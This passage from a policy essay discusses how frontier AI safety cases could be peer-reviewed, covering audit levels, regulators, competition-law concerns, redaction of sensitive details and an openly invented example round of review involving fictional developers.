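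The levels would prevent one common mistake in comparing developers. If Alder passed a short audit of its documents and Birch passed a long one with access to its models, both could advertise that they had "passed an independent audit". Assigning the audits different levels would make the distinction obvious. But the levels describe how thorough an audit was, so they can't show whose safeguards were better. Brundage and colleagues also say the scheme needs many more auditors, credible oversight of them, clear rules on liability, and incentives that reach every frontier developer. Most of those would have to come from governments.

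### What a regulator could add

The United States has more leading developers than any other country, but its federal review is voluntary. According to PPC Land (2026), an order that Trump signed on 2 June lets companies submit their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. Chris Fall, the head of the agency that tests these models, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Some members of the Standards Authority's working group doubted that the agency had the resources to test increasingly complex models, which was one reason they wanted the authority to run its own tests.

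A regulator can still require developers to file their arguments, set a deadline for answering the reviewers, and fine a company that misses it, without employing the best virologist or reading every test transcript. The EU's AI Office may already be able to do much of this with developers that have signed its code. But regulators are vulnerable to changes of government and pressure to protect national companies. The American restriction on British testing in September showed how quickly politics can interrupt a review.

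International pledges don't yet provide a binding peer review. In November 2026 Canada, France and four other countries signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to develop common technical standards. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments hadn't signed, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

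### Competition law and the "cartel"

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how they will compete, and a review that can delay a product somewhat resembles such an agreement. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let frontier developers coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that people could see this combination as "moat digging", meaning that leading companies might use safety rules to keep competitors out. OpenAI holds that no waiver is needed.

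Ferguson and OpenAI could both be right if the companies keep the review narrow. A reviewer who asks why Alder trusts a two-hour trial isn't helping anyone fix prices or divide up customers. An agreement to postpone the next generation of models is much closer to what the law forbids, because it limits what customers can buy. A broad waiver for "safety coordination" would cover both activities, and Ferguson has good reason to distrust it. The companies would have a better case if they described one specific review and asked whether the authorities objected to it.

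Another reason not to let developers judge each other's safety cases is that they could learn commercial secrets. If Alder's engineers read Birch's file, they may learn its launch date and what its next model can do. An independent reviewer could read both files and give Alder only the question it has to answer, so that very little commercial information passes between the two companies.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails, only who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, so Gomez doesn't seem to object to independent testing as such.

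His charge is strongest against the Standards Authority as planned, where three companies would help decide which models need assessment and which auditors may do the work. For example, they could require every developer to host ten full-time evaluators. Alder could easily pay for them, but Cedar, a much smaller company, might have to leave the market, even if two evaluators could have checked its only model. The three companies might cause this unintentionally, by writing rules that suit companies of their size.

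The body could give seats to smaller developers, customers and independent scientists, and publish its drafts with reasons. A developer could also meet the standard more cheaply if it showed that the result was as safe, which goal-based regulation allows anyway. But being small shouldn't excuse a company from review. If Cedar's model gives novices serious help with a pathogen, the harm to victims is the same however few people Cedar employs. A cartel charge may be a fair complaint about who sits on the committee, but that doesn't make it a good reason to ignore the committee's findings.

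### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A full safety case for a model that might help with weapons contains both trade secrets and information that a terrorist could use to harm people, and the two need different protection. Trade secrets lose most of their value within a few years, and a contract can protect them in the meantime. A working method for getting dangerous biology past a model's filters may stay dangerous for longer, and suing after a leak wouldn't help much.

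METR's reviews partly solve both problems. METR had the unredacted sabotage report, so it could judge what Anthropic had removed from the public version. It considered how much Anthropic had hidden, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing passages would change a reader's conclusion. The last check is the most useful for peer review, because if a trustworthy reviewer has read the hidden passages and confirms that they don't weaken the argument, the public can rely on it with a bit more confidence.

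This wouldn't satisfy everyone, since outsiders would have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Having one reviewer hold five developers' secrets is also dangerous, because a single break-in would expose them all. The safest approach is probably to keep the most hazardous files at the developer and have the reviewer read them there.

Common forms would also reduce how much data reviewers have to see. OpenAI supports Appia in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Appia is a project to turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that third parties can check. If Alder and Birch filled in the same form for a pathogen trial, including its length and the novices' training, a reviewer could compare the forms first and ask for raw data only where the forms differed.

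### One review round, from filing to a new standard

In the following illustrative round, the companies, numbers and deadlines are invented, and the regulator has powers that no American agency had in December 2026.

The regulator tells Alder, Birch and Cedar to file the same claim by 1 March: "The public version of our model gives a novice no meaningful help towards making a known pathogen." The standards body has written the form, on which each company has to describe its argument, its evidence, the length of any trial and what would change its mind.

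Alder argues that its model isn't capable enough to help. It gave 20 novices the model and another 20 a search engine, and set them all a harmless laboratory exercise. After two hours, one person in each group had finished. Birch argues that its filters work. Its novices began to succeed in the second week with the filters off, but did no better than the search-engine group with the filters on. Cedar files a short summary of Birch's approach without running its own trial, and the regulator sends it back.

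Independent reviewers read both trials in April. They notice that Alder stopped its trial long before the point where Birch's novices began to succeed, and they ask Alder why. Specialists from the other developers may also suggest questions, though they can't see Alder's file or vote on the result. One suggests checking whether Alder's novices had used a chatbot before, but prior use turns out not to matter.

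Alder has 30 days to answer. It replies that novices learn nothing useful after the first hour, but it has no data beyond the second hour. So the reviewers repeat the trial with Alder's model, this time for two weeks. 9 of the 20 novices with the model finish the exercise, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. Alder objects that the reviewers used a better-equipped laboratory. The objection is reasonable, but both groups used the same laboratory, so the equipment can't explain the gap between them.

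In June the regulator gives Alder a choice. It can add filters and show that they work, or withdraw the model from public sale until it has done so. Alder may appeal to a panel that includes nobody from a competing company, but it adds the filters.

The standards body drafts a change for all developers, at first requiring two-week trials. Elm, a small developer, points out that it has found the same problems in five days and at half the cost by giving novices a tutor. The final version therefore requires either a two-week trial or evidence that a shorter one finds as many problems. The regulator adopts it in September and gives companies three months to comply. The next round will test whether two weeks is long enough.

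Six months is slow when developers release new models every few months. Anthropic released two newer models within about ten weeks of Claude Opus 5.5. By September, Alder might have replaced the model the reviewers tested, but the finding about short trials would also apply to its successor, so the round would still be worthwhile. An urgent fault, such as a filter that stopped working, would need a faster procedure.

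| Step | Who could do it best | What existed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the common claim and form | a standards body, with small developers and outsiders on it | plans for the Standards Authority, and early work on shared specifications |
| Make every developer file | a regulator | some reporting duties in California and the EU |
| Compare the files and repeat tests | independent reviewers who see several developers | METR's report on four companies |
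| Suggest reasons the argument might fail | reviewers, with specialists from rival developers | the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered models only |
| Make the developer answer and fix the fault | a regulator | possibly the EU's AI Office, though no public case |
| Draft the new standard | a standards body, using the reviewers' findings | no working arrangement |
| Make the standard binding | a regulator or legislature | Australia's proposal, without a draft bill |

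Companies could try a round of review without a regulator by signing a contract that lets reviewers publish any question left unanswered after 30 days. Insurers and large customers could then refuse to deal with a developer that stayed silent. That pressure might have made Alder explain its two-hour trial, but it probably wouldn't have made Alder withdraw a profitable model unless most of its customers cared about the answer.
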